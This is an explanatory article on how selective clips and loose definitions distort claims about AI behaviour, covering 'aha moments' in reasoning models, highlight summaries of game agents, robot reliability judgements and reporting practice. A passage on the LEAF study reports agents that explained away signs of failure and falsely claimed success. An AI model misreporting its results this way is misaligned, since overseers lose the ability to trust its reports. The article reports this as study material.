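Liu and colleagues also found a reason why responses might grow without any improvement in reasoning. Standard GRPO divides the reward or penalty for a response by its length. Each token in a wrong response of 8,000 tokens therefore receives an eighth of the penalty it would in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. The researchers removed this division and trained a small model. Its responses grew at first but did not keep growing as they did under standard GRPO. Wrong answers became much shorter, and accuracy did not suffer.

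### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of many openly released models. It measured how often each model wrote the word per 1,000 tokens while solving problems from MATH-500, a standard 500-question maths test.

Eighteen of the models had gone straight to reinforcement learning from a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Their maths accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of them still used the word fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

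| Model trained by reinforcement learning | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner, 4B (the one exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 RL-Zero, 7B | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo RL-Zero, 7B | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Small Qwen model first taught to write "wait" | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

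OLMo-3 is especially informative because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. During early training on general text, the model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 4.03 after a middle stage that included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make "wait" more common. It did not when Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO. They also taught a small Qwen model to open its sentences with "Wait" and then trained it by reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, the word did not occur once in three million tokens. Many of this model's longer answers had earned no reward because the response limit cut them off. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a higher limit, and "wait" still almost disappeared.

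All these training runs used models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while R1-Zero has 671 billion. But R1-Zero seems to fit the same pattern as OLMo-3, because its base model already wrote "wait" occasionally, and the word became much more common during training.

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make such behaviour more common, but some teams make the stronger claim that it emerges. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, lists self-verification among five behaviours that emerged spontaneously. To show that a behaviour is new, a team has to report how often the base model shows it. General-Reasoner comes closest to showing this. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model used the word mostly to correct itself. However, Kou and colleagues suspect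 that the habit was latent in the base model, whose training data included extra material on reasoning.

The same team tested whether "wait" is connected with mistakes. They gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a correct solution, or a copy with one planted arithmetic error, and let the model continue. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared within two sentences after 47.1 per cent of the beginnings with an error and 19.9 per cent of those without. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent. The researchers had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors, but the model became better at distinguishing faulty beginnings from sound ones, although it also gave more false alarms. This is stronger evidence of error detection than any transcript, but it covers only planted arithmetic errors and doesn't show whether the model fixed them.

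### A definition and a million responses

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the largest study of "aha moments", tests whether changing course in the middle of a response leads to better answers. The two Princeton researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths questions, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. They also trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on maths alone.

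They tested each model at regular checkpoints, taking eight responses per problem at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of words is). This produced just over a million responses. They counted a response as containing a shift if it had a cue such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially changed its plan.

An "aha moment" had to meet a stricter definition, which applies to one problem at one checkpoint:

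1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model almost always failed the problem.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, its responses to the problem rarely contained a shift.
3. At the current checkpoint, responses with a shift are correct more often than the model's responses overall.

The third condition can be written as

P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ

where δ is the smallest gain that counts. By default, the researchers set all three thresholds to one in eight, but they also tried other values.

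This matches the popular idea of a sudden discovery, but it can exclude a useful habit. If a model learned early in training to reconsider its work and then solved hundreds of problems that way, it would soon fail the second condition on most of them, because its earlier responses would already contain shifts.

With only eight responses per problem, a single response can also determine the result. In one of the paper's examples, a maths problem about inverse cosines, only one of the eight responses contained a shift, and it was the only one marked correct, so the measured gain was 87.5 percentage points. But its recorded answer is −1/27, while the correct answer is 27, so the "aha moment" may be a marking error.

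Across all models and problems, 6.31 per cent of responses contained a shift. In the smallest model, 2.57 per cent of responses with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44 per cent of the rest. "Aha moments" in the strict sense were rarer still. The researchers concluded that shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour rather than a way for the model to correct itself.

### Why the accuracy gap is misleading

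Most of the gap in accuracy between responses with a shift (2.57 per cent) and those without (16.44 per cent) comes from mixing three kinds of problem. The smallest model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift, and it shifted in 14.3 per cent of its responses to these puzzles, compared with 2.6 per cent in maths and 1.2 per cent in crosswords. As a result, Rush Hour accounts for about 83 per cent of the responses with a shift, and nearly all of those were bound to be wrong. Without Rush Hour, accuracy is about 15 per cent with a shift and 28 per cent without, so responses without a shift are less than twice as accurate, instead of more than six times.

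The same problem arises within maths, because a model is more likely to change course on a hard question. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The model gets 90 per cent of the easy ones right and shifts in 1 per cent of its responses to them. It gets 10 per cent of the hard ones right and shifts in 9 per cent. Even if shifting never changes an answer, responses with a shift will be correct 18 per cent of the time and the others 52 per cent, because nine out of ten shifts occur on hard questions.

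d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore also estimated the effect with a statistical model that accounts for which problem each response was trying to solve.

| Model and task | Raw gap in accuracy (percentage points) | Gap after accounting for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, maths | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | +10.5 | +3.3 (not significant) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | −0.02 | −0.03 |
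| Qwen 7B, maths | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 8B, maths | −17.6 | −5.3 |

In maths, the gap shrinks by more than half in every model, and by more than three-quarters in Qwen 7B. What remains is still clearly negative. (The paper's appendix lists much smaller effects for the 1.5-billion model in maths at lower temperatures. Those numbers equal the raw gap multiplied by the share of responses with a shift, so they aren't comparable.)

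Even the adjusted figures don't show that shifting does harm. Two responses to the same problem can start differently, and the one that starts with a mistake is more likely to contain a "wait" and to end in a wrong answer. The planted errors in OLMo-3 did make "wait" more likely. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers could stop a response just before the "wait", prevent the model from writing it, and see whether the continuation is correct more or less often than the original.

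A shift may also have used up tokens that the model needed. The maths instructions set a limit of 750 tokens, so a model that abandoned one method halfway had little room to complete another, whereas R1-Zero could write more than 40 times as much.

### Telling the model to reconsider

The researchers ran one experiment of this kind, but they added reconsideration instead of removing it. After the model answered a question, they ran it again with the same settings and an extra sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step.

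The second attempt raised the smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. In a slightly larger set of maths responses, accuracy rose by 15.4 points on the 20 per cent where the model had been most uncertain about its next words, and by 5.8 points on the rest. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 points on Rush Hour.

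Each question served as its own comparison, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gain. Reconsidering can therefore help a model even if its spontaneous shifts usually accompany wrong answers. The researchers tried three wordings, all of which warned the model that its reasoning might be wrong. Testing a neutral sentence, such as "Please continue", would help to show whether the warning mattered or only the extra text.

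The benefit did not extend to every model, although the abstract describes it as reliable. In maths, Qwen 7B gained 5.97 points in a smaller sample, while Llama lost 4.19.

### What the study can tell us about DeepSeek's models

About 70 per cent of the million responses came from the model with 1.5 billion parameters, which training hardly improved. Its maths score rose from 31 to 35 per cent and its Rush Hour score from zero to 0.01 per cent, whereas R1-Zero's competition score rose fivefold. The researchers found that shifts did not become more frequent or more useful during training, but a model that improved so little may not be a good test of whether they do.

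The choice of model also matters because, as Kou and colleagues found, reinforcement learning almost never teaches Qwen2.5 models to write "wait" if they didn't write it before. A study that starts from one of these models and looks for cue words will therefore probably find few, regardless of what happens in a model like R1-Zero.

The shifts were also partly prompted. The crossword instructions told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever an answer failed its checks, and the maths instructions told it to repeat its steps if it spotted an error.

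The method relies on explicit cues, so it misses changes of approach that have none. Human readers checked 100 of the smallest model's maths responses that contained no cue and found no shifts. By the rule of three, up to about 3 per cent of such responses could still contain a shift, which is as high as the rate of detected shifts in maths.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, but their paper reports incompatible results. According to the main text, between 0.00 and 0.25 per cent of R1's responses to MATH-500 contained a shift, depending on the temperature. The rate is 4.96 per cent in a summary table and 4.70 to 5.17 per cent in a detailed appendix table.

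The higher figures are more credible. The detailed table gives the number of shifts at each temperature, such as 188 in 4,000 responses. The four temperatures covered by the summary table total 793 shifts in 16,000 responses, or 4.96 per cent, so the two tables agree. No such counts support the range in the main text, which may be left over from an earlier draft. Because of that range, the researchers also wrote that R1 shifted too rarely for a stable comparison, although they had about 200 cases at each temperature.

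In these cases, R1 was correct 20.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent when it did not shift, though this comparison does not account for difficulty. Both figures are far below the 97.3 per cent that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for the same model on MATH-500. Something about the test conditions, perhaps a limit on length, must have lowered the model's accuracy, so its behaviour in this test may not be typical.

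### How the base rate depends on the definition

The same small model, solving the same maths problems at the highest of the four temperatures, has several different rates of "insight" in *The Illusion of Insight*:

| What counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| The response contains a cue word | 1.20% of responses |
| It contains a cue, and GPT-4o finds a change of plan | 0.30% or 2.17% of responses, depending on the table |
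| It meets the strict three-part definition | 0.08% or 0.36% of responses, depending on the table |
| The strict definition, counting each problem at each checkpoint once | 0.57% of cases |

Some of these differences are expected, because a stricter rule should find fewer cases. But the rates of 1.20 and 2.17 per cent can't both be right for the same responses. A change of plan only counts if the response also contains a cue, so it can't be more common than cues. The tables must use different data or different rules, and the paper doesn't explain which.

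Liu and colleagues counted a question if at least one of its eight responses contained reflection, so the selection formula applies here too. If R1 shifts in 4.96 per cent of its responses and the responses are independent, 33 per cent of questions would have at least one shift. The same behaviour could therefore be accurately reported as occurring in a twentieth of responses or in a third of questions. DeepSeek's list would produce a higher rate still, since few long solutions lack the word "but".

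Applying a written definition also takes judgement. For *The Illusion of Insight*, volunteers read 20 responses and decided whether each contained a change in thinking. Agreement between volunteers averaged 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's agreement with their majority verdict was higher, at 0.79, but 20 responses is a small sample.

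An automated judge can reverse a trend. Kou and colleagues asked a panel of experts to label 60 sentences written by OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. After the team weighted the sample to represent all sentences, the experts' labels implied that the share of real revisions had risen from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent. One language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, while another's showed a rise. Researchers who choose their definition or judge after seeing such results can support either conclusion, so it helps to fix both beforehand.

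DeepSeek's transcript contains the cue "wait" three times in a row, so a word count would include it. But the model then returns to the same equation and squares both sides again. Unless the model changed its plan after the excerpt ends, the most famous "aha moment" would not count as a shift under d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's rule.

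## What viewers conclude from chosen clips

DeepSeek printed one striking transcript and left readers to judge how typical it was. Several research teams have tested how well people make such judgements, mostly by showing them short videos of game-playing agents and robots. Some have found that people can be better at telling a strong agent from a weak one when they see highlight clips chosen by a sensible rule than when they see random clips. But someone who can rank two agents may still not know how often either does a particular thing.

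### Scoring a moment by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, looked for a way to show people what an agent can do without making them watch hours of play. They compared the result to the videos that sports scouts watch, except that they wanted failures to appear as well as successes. Their method uses the agent's own estimates of future reward. If Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s, the importance of the state is

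I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

A large gap means that a wrong move would lose the agent a lot of reward. The table gives invented values for three moments in Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts.

| Moment | Up | Left | Right | Down | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ghost is just below | 900 | 850 | 820 | 100 | 800 | 50 |
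| A ghost that can be eaten is just above | 700 | 450 | 440 | 430 | 270 | 250 |
| No ghost is near | 640 | 630 | 625 | 610 | 30 | 10 |

HIGHLIGHTS would rank the moment with the dangerous ghost first and the quiet moment last. In the experiments, the program searched 50 simulated games, kept the five highest-ranked moments and showed each in a 40-step clip. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also avoids clips that closely resemble each other.

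### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. The researchers hid the scores, showed people clips of two agents side by side and asked which one should play on their behalf. People earned a ten-cent bonus for choosing the better agent.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips. If 60 per cent of choices were correct with random clips, for example, 78 per cent would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high.

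People did worst with clips from the start of play, which is what they would see if they watched an agent until they ran out of time. These clips were especially misleading when people compared the strongest and weakest agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir suspected that the strongest agent took more risks early in play, because participants often called its play risky. The clips were unrepresentative even though nobody had chosen them for effect.

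*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with deep neural networks and added heat maps like those used on Breakout. It changed the importance score to the best action's value minus the second-best, because the agents had nine actions and the worst one's value was often meaningless. In the invented table, this change would move the edible ghost to the top. Two rules that could both be described as choosing "the most important states" can therefore select different moments for a summary.

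The 133 participants saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without heat maps. The three agents had learned from different rewards: one from the normal score, one only from eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy, then chose the better player in each pair of agents.

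Without heat maps, people who saw the selected clips made 2.1 correct choices out of three on average, compared with 1.63 for those who saw random clips. Guessing would give 1.5, so five short random clips barely helped with this task. The selected clips also helped people identify the important objects, with an average score of 2.5 compared with 1.5. Heat maps did not significantly improve performance on either task, and most participants did not mention them when explaining their answers.

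The advantage of selected clips may not hold in general. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2022 follow-up, HIGHLIGHTS summaries made only a "fairly limited" contribution to people's performance. Showing people which kinds of reward the agent expected from each action helped more.

### Why a good ranking can come with a bad estimate

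The HIGHLIGHTS score ignores whether the agent's move turned out well. Clips that an editor chose for their successes would give viewers almost no evidence of how common success is, but if Pac-Man escapes in four of five dangerous moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, viewers learn a little about how well it copes with danger. These clips can help people compare agents, just as a hard exam can help a teacher compare students.

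But the score also doesn't reflect how often such moments arise. Suppose an agent gets cornered by ghosts five times in 50 games, and these are its highest-scoring moments. All five clips will show a cornered Pac-Man, but they could look much the same if it had been cornered 500 times. A viewer who knows the rule can tell that the moments are unusual, but not how unusual. Huber and colleagues picked their five moments from 10,000 recorded steps.

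Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, such as a ghost catching Pac-Man once. They recommended telling viewers how likely the agent is to encounter each state, so that people don't give one event too much or too little weight. Their participants also seemed unaware of what the clips left out. In the second experiment, people chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones, but they were no more confident.

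Viewers may not be able to tell from highlight clips which agent is better. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing agents, points out that two agents may act alike in the moments with the most at stake but differ greatly in overall ability. Their HIGHLIGHTS summaries, which show those moments, would then look similar.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closer to measuring what viewers believe about frequency. It tested 11 ways of choosing clips from Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. Participants watched three agents, described to them only as "players", and marked the regions where they thought each one normally spent more time. The researchers compared the answers of 77 people with records of 2,000 games per agent. In the table, 0 means the answers matched the records and 1 means they were as different as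 possible.

| Clips shown | Best agent | Agent that sees cars from further away | Agent that fears water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable moments | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Least favourable moments | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Common situations | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Rare situations | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Moments when the agent was uncertain | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

No rule for choosing clips worked for all three agents. Even clips of common situations gave people a poor idea of where one agent spent its time, and clips of bad moments made people underestimate the best agent. Yet the choice of clips did not significantly affect how confident people were. The researchers suggested adding numerical measures of performance to the clips, because viewers may extrapolate beyond what they see.

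### Betting on a robot

Experiments with robots have measured perceived reliability more directly. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people bet on whether a robot arm would put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers made the ratings negative for bets on the coin, giving a scale from −5 to +5.

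The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed by a success. One successful run raised the average score by 1.3 points. The score fell by 3.4 points when the robot failed to grip the bottle and by 2.5 when it froze. The score hardly changed when the robot threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, and 42 per cent of those who saw this counted it as a success. Evidence that the type of failure mattered was weak overall (p = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). People rated the robot about as highly when it failed and then succeeded in the same video as when it never failed.

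After everyone had watched two more successes, 95 per cent of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, including most of those who had seen it fail. A robot that succeeds only half the time will succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time, and someone filming it would need six attempts on average to record two successes in a row.

Nobody can say whether the participants were overconfident, because a person secretly controlled the arm to act out each video, so the robot had no success rate of its own to compare with their bets. A bet also shows only whether someone thinks success is more or less likely than a coin toss. A confidence rating of 4 could mean 70 per cent to one person and 95 per cent to another.

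*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used real success rates for 16 household tasks from published tests of general-purpose robot models. The 112 participants read different combinations of success rates and descriptions of failures, said how confident they were in the robot, and then watched one attempt. A program randomly chose whether they saw a success or a failure, with the chance of a success equal to the robot's real success rate on that task.

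People's predictions improved significantly only when they were given a success rate for the task itself, and they were then right 61.9 per cent of the time. Someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better, because the robots succeeded about 66 per cent of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, since the researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. People made their predictions before seeing the video, so the experiment can't show how a clip would have changed those predictions.

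*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) measured how people's trust in a robot and their perception of its intelligence changed after different failures, but it did not measure expected success. When the robot froze, showing more awareness of its failure made no significant difference to how intelligent people thought it was.

### Asking viewers for a number

None of these experiments asked people to estimate how often an agent shows a behaviour after watching clips chosen because they contain it. To measure this, a team could start with an agent whose base rate it has already counted, for example 200 cases in 5,000 episodes, or 4 per cent. It would randomly assign each viewer to one of four groups:

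- five clips drawn at random
- five HIGHLIGHTS clips
- five clips chosen because they contain the behaviour
- no clips, to find out what people expect beforehand

Everyone would read the same description of the behaviour and estimate how many of the agent's next 100 episodes would include it. The team would pay more for answers closer to the true rate. If the average answer was 40 after the chosen clips and 10 with no clips, the selection would have added 30 percentage points to people's estimates. Telling half of each group how the team chose the clips, and from how many episodes, would show whether viewers can correct for selection.

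The random clips might mislead people too. At a base rate of 4 per cent, about 82 per cent of viewers shown five random clips would see no example of the behaviour, and many might conclude that the agent never does it. The team should therefore repeat the experiment with agents whose base rates are, say, 1 and 50 per cent.

### When an agent looks worse than it is

Clips can also make viewers underrate an agent. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning jitter, rapidly reversing their movements. DQN, for example, twitches its Breakout paddle back and forth while the ball is far away. This looks stupid, perhaps because a healthy animal rarely moves like that. Animals use energy and risk injury whenever they move, but most simulated agents do neither. For a typical game-playing agent, "do nothing" is one action in a list, and choosing "left" or "right" instead carries no extra penalty.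 Most agents also can't think harder by standing still, because their networks do the same amount of computation at every step.

If the ball will take 30 frames to return and the paddle needs 10 to get into position, the agent can waste 20 frames without losing anything. If it values "left" at 5.001 and "right" at 5.000, a tiny change in the picture can reverse the order and turn the paddle round. HIGHLIGHTS would tend to leave out such a moment because the two values are almost equal, but random clips would often include it. In Sokoban, by contrast, the agent lost points for every step, so its pacing needed an explanation.

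Jitter can be harmful. If small changes in the picture keep reversing an agent's choice, its value estimates may be unreliable, and the same fault could lead to a bad move when a mistake matters more. A team could test this by holding the paddle still whenever the action values are nearly equal. If the score rose, viewers were right to see the twitching as a flaw, but if it stayed the same, the twitching was harmless.

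A robot's jitter may come from its motion controller, the software that turns a policy's target positions into movement, rather than from the policy itself. In *JitterVLA*, Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues (2026) replayed identical commands through different controllers. The commands arrived at irregular intervals, so a controller that jumped to each new target moved the robot abruptly even if the targets were sensible. In simulations based on the hand movements of 20 people, a controller that moved gradually between targets reduced the sharpest jolts by 83 per cent, but strayed about 2 centimetres further from the intended path. On a real robot arm, it reduced the jolts by only 3 to 14 per cent.

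Other studies have found that timing alone can change what people think of a robot. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) found that pauses made a robot seem less competent and less confident, while speed hardly affected how competent it seemed. But *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025) found that a robot seemed more intelligent when it stopped for longer before lifting an object. People may read a pause just before a difficult step as thought and other pauses as hesitation. The 2025 result could also be due to chance, since only ten people took part and they gave seven ratings for each movement.

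Ogunwoye and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the movements. Their method could provide pairs of clips for such a test, in which the same commands produce a jerky movement in one clip and a smooth one in the other. If both robots had completed the same tasks but viewers expected the smooth one to succeed more often in its next 100 attempts, the difference between their estimates would measure how much jitter alone lowers them.

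## Reporting rules for full release, counts across seeds and definitions fixed in advance

Viewers can't tell from a clip how many episodes its editor searched unless its publishers say so. Publishers have four remedies, each for a different distortion: they can label the clip as selected, state beside it how often the behaviour occurs, release the other episodes, or define the behaviour before anyone looks at the results.

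### Saying how the clips were chosen

Labelling a video as cherry-picked takes almost no effort. The website *Goal Misgeneralization* shows agents that keep their skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. One agent plays CoinRun, a platform game about dodging monsters and collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the monsters but headed for the end of the level instead of the coin. The site labels its CoinRun videos "cherry-picked" and links to randomly selected ones. For another task, in which an agent follows a partner from place to place, it shows only random videos.

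The label corrects the impression that the clips are typical, and the random videos let viewers estimate a rate. If the agent ignored the coin in all of ten random videos, the rate would probably be above 74 per cent (the exact 95 per cent lower limit). But random episodes from one trained agent don't show what other seeds would produce, and a viewer who never follows the link sees only the chosen clips.

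Another team studied a CoinRun agent and gave its failure rate, about one level in 200, before showing any failures. The team then went through a few cherry-picked failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy hid a circular saw from view, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped into the saw. Without the failure rate, a series of such failures would have made a strong agent look weak.

The team also sorted failures by cause. In a test of 10,000 levels, the agent hit a saw in 0.37 per cent and a moving enemy in 0.28 per cent. The saw accident therefore belongs to the most common type of failure, but readers can't tell from these figures how often an enemy had hidden the saw.

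### Success rates beside the footage

In October 2019, OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* included an unedited, real-time video of a robot hand solving the puzzle. Below the video, OpenAI wrote that the hand succeeded 60 per cent of the time, and only 20 per cent of the time when the cube was as scrambled as possible. A viewer who read those rates would know that the video did not show a typical attempt at a hard scramble.

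The accompanying paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), reports that both figures come from the same ten trials of one trained policy. The exact 95 per cent interval is 26 to 88 per cent for six successes out of ten, and 3 to 56 per cent for two out of ten. The researchers used one scramble for all the trials, drawn at random with the World Cube Association's software. To save work, they gave the hand a solved cube and had it perform the scramble, which is as difficult as undoing it. The 60 per cent figure is the share of trials in which the hand completed at least 22 of the 43 steps in the full sequence.

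The cube in these trials had built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the hand used cameras alone, it got halfway in two of ten trials and never finished. The uncut video that the paper recommends starts from a scrambled cube, so it isn't one of the counted trials.

The researchers counted successes, but not the behaviours a viewer might find most interesting. They wrote that the hand sometimes turned the wrong face, and that their best policies could usually turn it back and carry on. They gave no rate for these recoveries, which look like an agent noticing its own mistake, so "usually" could mean 55 per cent of the time or 95. They also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand could still make several moves under each condition, but they did not measure how much worse it did.

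*Cube Controversy*, a news item about the project, reports that critics accused OpenAI of overstating its claim to have taught a robot to solve the cube. As OpenAI's post said, the neural networks had learned to turn the cube, while a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, computed which turns to make. Publishing a success rate doesn't help if readers think "solve" means something the researchers never tested.

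A success rate can also go out of date. The same team took its earlier policy for turning a block in the hand and ran it again on its current equipment. The average number of successes in a row fell from 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because the equipment had changed. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy for folding T-shirts that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions.

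Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that researchers report the number of attempts as well as the percentage, describe the starting conditions, and say how often each kind of failure occurred. In one of their examples, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the other in 14, so they seem almost identical. But six of the first policy's seven failures came from failing to grasp the bar or dropping it too early. The second policy picked up the bar every time, and all six of its failures came from taking it to the wrong place. A clip of one such failure from each policy would be informative because the counts show that both are typical.

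### Keeping every episode

A published count covers only the question the team thought to ask. If the team releases every episode, other people can investigate new questions, as they could in chess after DeepMind released some of AlphaZero's games. Kress-Gazit and colleagues called for robotics researchers to release their evaluation rollouts and observed that few did.

Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, released 3,718 labelled robot episodes in November 2026. People controlled the robots in 600 of them to provide training demonstrations. The other 3,118 are rollouts of seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks, such as folding a tea towel. The robots failed in 73 per cent of the rollouts. The team had compared its benchmark with eight other real-robot benchmarks and found that none had released rollouts labelled for success and failure.

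The release includes sessions that the team left out of the ranking published in *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026). The ranking covers 2,518 rollouts, of which 690 (27.4 per cent) succeeded. Subtracting these from the full set leaves 600 rollouts, of which only 34 (5.7 per cent) succeeded. The lower rate has an innocent explanation, since the omitted sessions repeated some of the weaker policies and used an earlier checkpoint of one of them. But a reader who saw only the ranking would not know how badly those sessions had gone.

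Even this release has gaps. Only one operator judged each rollout. Nobody recorded where the objects started, so outsiders can't check, for example, whether a policy fails mainly when an object is on the left. The team cut successful recordings at the moment of success but let failures run until the operator stopped them, so outsiders can't tell whether a robot stops when it has finished. The metadata also doesn't mark which rollouts counted towards the ranking. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but the same kind of release would work for reinforcement learning.

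*Mulligan* (2026), a study of how robots can learn from corrections, released a video of every evaluation episode behind its main comparisons, with the outcome and the list of starting positions. The operators did not know which policy they were testing. In the real-world experiments, however, each policy came from a single training run, so even a complete set of videos can't show how much training runs differ.

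An archive from November 2026 bears closely on whether an agent can recognise its own success. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language-model agents that controlled a simulated robot arm. Each of the 40 tasks contained a hidden trap, such as a lock that opened only when the key turned anticlockwise. The agents received no verdict on an attempt until they ended it or ran out of time. An agent that ended its attempt had to state whether it had completed the task, so the researchers could compare its claim with the actual result.

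A program also recorded every error and repair. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, succeeded on its first attempt in 50 per cent of 120 trials, and 87 per cent of those successes included a mistake it had repaired. But agents often noticed that something looked wrong, explained it away and claimed success. An editor could use the same archive to make a clip of an agent checking its work or a clip of one fooling itself.

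A second attempt can also succeed by luck. Xie and colleagues therefore compared agents that remembered the failure with fresh agents given the same task. The agents that remembered did consistently better, which is evidence that they had learned something from the first attempt. The team released 3,303 attempts, including 2,260 failures, with images, actions and the agents' written reasoning.

### Counting a behaviour throughout training

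Evaluation episodes show only the finished agent. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, measured how behaviour changed during training, using about 11,000 training rollouts of one language-model agent and 53,000 of another. Both agents had started from the same model and trained with the same method, but on different practice problems. (The first run's listed settings imply about 24,600 rollouts by its final step, so the 11,000 are probably not the complete record.)

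Between tests before and after training, the number of self-correction phrases per attempt rose by 81 per cent in the first agent and fell by 59 per cent in the second. A team that had trained only one of them could have reported that reinforcement learning teaches agents to correct themselves or teaches them not to, depending on which agent it had trained.

The percentages also don't show the starting points. The first agent went from 0.63 self-correction phrases per attempt to 1.14, and the second from 19.7 to 8.0, so the second still used far more of them after the drop. The starting points probably differ because the team tested the first agent on software problems and the second, apparently, on financial ones. The first agent also wrote 53 per cent more text after training, so its self-correction phrases became only about 18 per cent more frequent for a given length of text.

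Late in the first agent's training, its average reward fell from a peak of about 0.51 to 0.13, and about 80 per cent of its attempts ran out of time. Self-correction increased sharply in the same period, so an editor looking for the rollouts with the most self-correction would have found many of them when the agent was doing worst. The team had saved its final checkpoint before this collapse. Readers can see that self-correction rose as reward fell only if both are plotted over the whole run.

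### Fixing the question before looking at the answers

Even with complete records, researchers can disagree about what counts as an example. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hold the cup above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tip it over. Two of them thought the attempt had failed, and the third thought it had succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed criteria beforehand and having someone else apply them, since a second person is more likely to notice what the criteria leave out.

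Pre-registration makes such decisions public and dated before the researchers examine the data. For a claim about an agent's behaviour, a team would need to fix five things:

- **The definition.** It should describe movements or words that an observer can identify, without terms like "realises".
- **The detector.** This may be a program, a group of people or a language model with a fixed prompt. Kou and colleagues found that changing the language model could turn a rise in self-correction into a fall.
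- **The seeds and checkpoint.** Otherwise the team can add seeds until one shows the behaviour, or search for the best moment in training.
- **The episodes.** The plan should give their number and starting conditions, and say which ones the team will exclude, for example because the simulator crashed.
- **The threshold.** The team should state which result would support the claim and which would count against it.

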